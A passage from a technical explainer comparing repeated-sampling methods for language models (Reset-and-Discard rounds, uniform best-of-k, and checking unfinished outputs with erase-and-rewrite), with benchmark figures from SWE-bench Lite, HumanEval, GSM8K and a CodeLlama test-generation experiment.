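The largest reported savings come from a comparison with a program that retries each prompt until it solves it. On 266 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, Reset-and-Discard needed 922 attempts to solve a quarter of the issues, while the other program needed 16,165. The savings over a uniform k are much smaller. Reset-and-Discard was in its fourth or fifth round at the 922nd attempt, so five attempts at every issue, or 1,330 in total, would have solved at least as many.

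Reset-and-Discard's advantage nearly disappears if the uniform method also stops at the first success. After k complete rounds, Reset-and-Discard has made up to k attempts at each prompt, stopping at the first success, just as the uniform method would with a limit of k. Both methods therefore solve the same prompts with the same number of attempts. Working in rounds still helps because the user doesn't have to choose k beforehand, and an interrupted run has spread its attempts well across the prompts.

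Meir and colleagues also tried several attempts per prompt in each round on the 164 HumanEval problems. With a total budget averaging two attempts per problem, a small Llama model solved 80.0% of the problems when each round made one attempt per problem and 73.1% when each round made two. Their pseudo-code stops at a success, but these percentages fit a program that always makes both attempts. The comparison is therefore between Reset-and-Discard and a uniform k of 2, and Reset-and-Discard solves more problems because it reuses the attempts that k = 2 wastes on solved ones.

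The number of attempts a solved prompt is worth also determines when to stop the rounds. If a solved prompt is worth 40 attempts, the program should stop once the expected success rate of the next round falls below one in 40. For the earlier mix of prompts with p = 0.5 and p = 0.02, this happens after seven rounds.

Meir and colleagues also tried telling the model about its previous wrong answer before each new attempt. On GSM8K, with two attempts per problem, this lowered the small model's coverage from 98.2% to 94.2% and raised a 70-billion-parameter model's from 97.0% to 97.5%. They told the models only that the answer was wrong, so the result isn't evidence against feedback that identifies the mistake.

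### Checking unfinished outputs

Best-of-k finishes every candidate before checking it, even if the first line already breaks a rule. Botta and colleagues show how much extra generation this can require, using a generator that writes D random binary digits when only a string of zeros is acceptable. A whole string succeeds with probability 1/2^D, so the generator writes D·2^D digits on average. If a checker rejects each wrong digit as it appears, the average falls to 2D. For D = 20, that is 40 digits instead of about 21 million.

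A similar saving is possible with the 26-sentence alphabet story from COMPLEXIF. Suppose each sentence starts with the right letter 80% of the time, independently of the others. A whole story then succeeds 0.3% of the time, so best-of-k needs about 8,600 sentences for one success. Checking each sentence and rewriting only the failures takes about 33 sentences.

This works only if the checker can tell from an unfinished text whether a valid ending is still possible. A banned word or a wrong first letter is easy to spot, but a text that will exceed its word limit looks fine until it does. For some constraints, the partial check is as hard as the whole task. Suppose the task is to choose items whose weights add up to an exact total. Checking a finished selection takes one sum, but deciding whether a partial selection can still reach the total means solving the rest of the problem.

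Checking as the model writes also changes how likely each valid output is. Suppose the generator writes random binary digits and the only rule is that the string must contain a zero. The checker intervenes only at the last digit, and only if all the others are ones. It then forces a zero, which makes this string twice as likely as any other valid one. Redrawing whole strings until one passes would keep all valid strings equally likely. In ordinary text, the equivalent is a passage that meets the constraint through an awkward fix at the end.

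In the CodeLlama test, when the trained checker predicted a mistake, the program could erase the last four tokens and rewrite them with the model's most likely tokens, up to four times per output. Botta and colleagues compared this with ordinary sampling and with a line-by-line form of best-of-k, which draws several versions of each line and keeps the one the checker ranks highest.

| Method | Distinct, correct test cases | Tokens generated |
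|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% | 38,231 |
| Erase and rewrite | 71.4% | 39,443 |
| Best of 2 per line | 68.4% | 39,364 |
| Best of 4 per line | 62.3% | 65,496 |
| Best of 8 per line | 55.9% | 122,933 |

Erasing and rewriting beat the best of eight per line with about a third of the tokens. Its lead over the best of two is small enough to be noise, given five repetitions. One possible reason larger values of k did worse is that the measure counts only distinct test cases, and always keeping the line the checker scores highest may reduce variety. Botta and colleagues did not test best-of-k on whole outputs, so the experiment doesn't show at what k it would match erasing and rewriting.

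A user who can only send prompts and receive answers can't erase and rewrite. The program in this test had to control the model token by token, and its checker read the model's internal activations.
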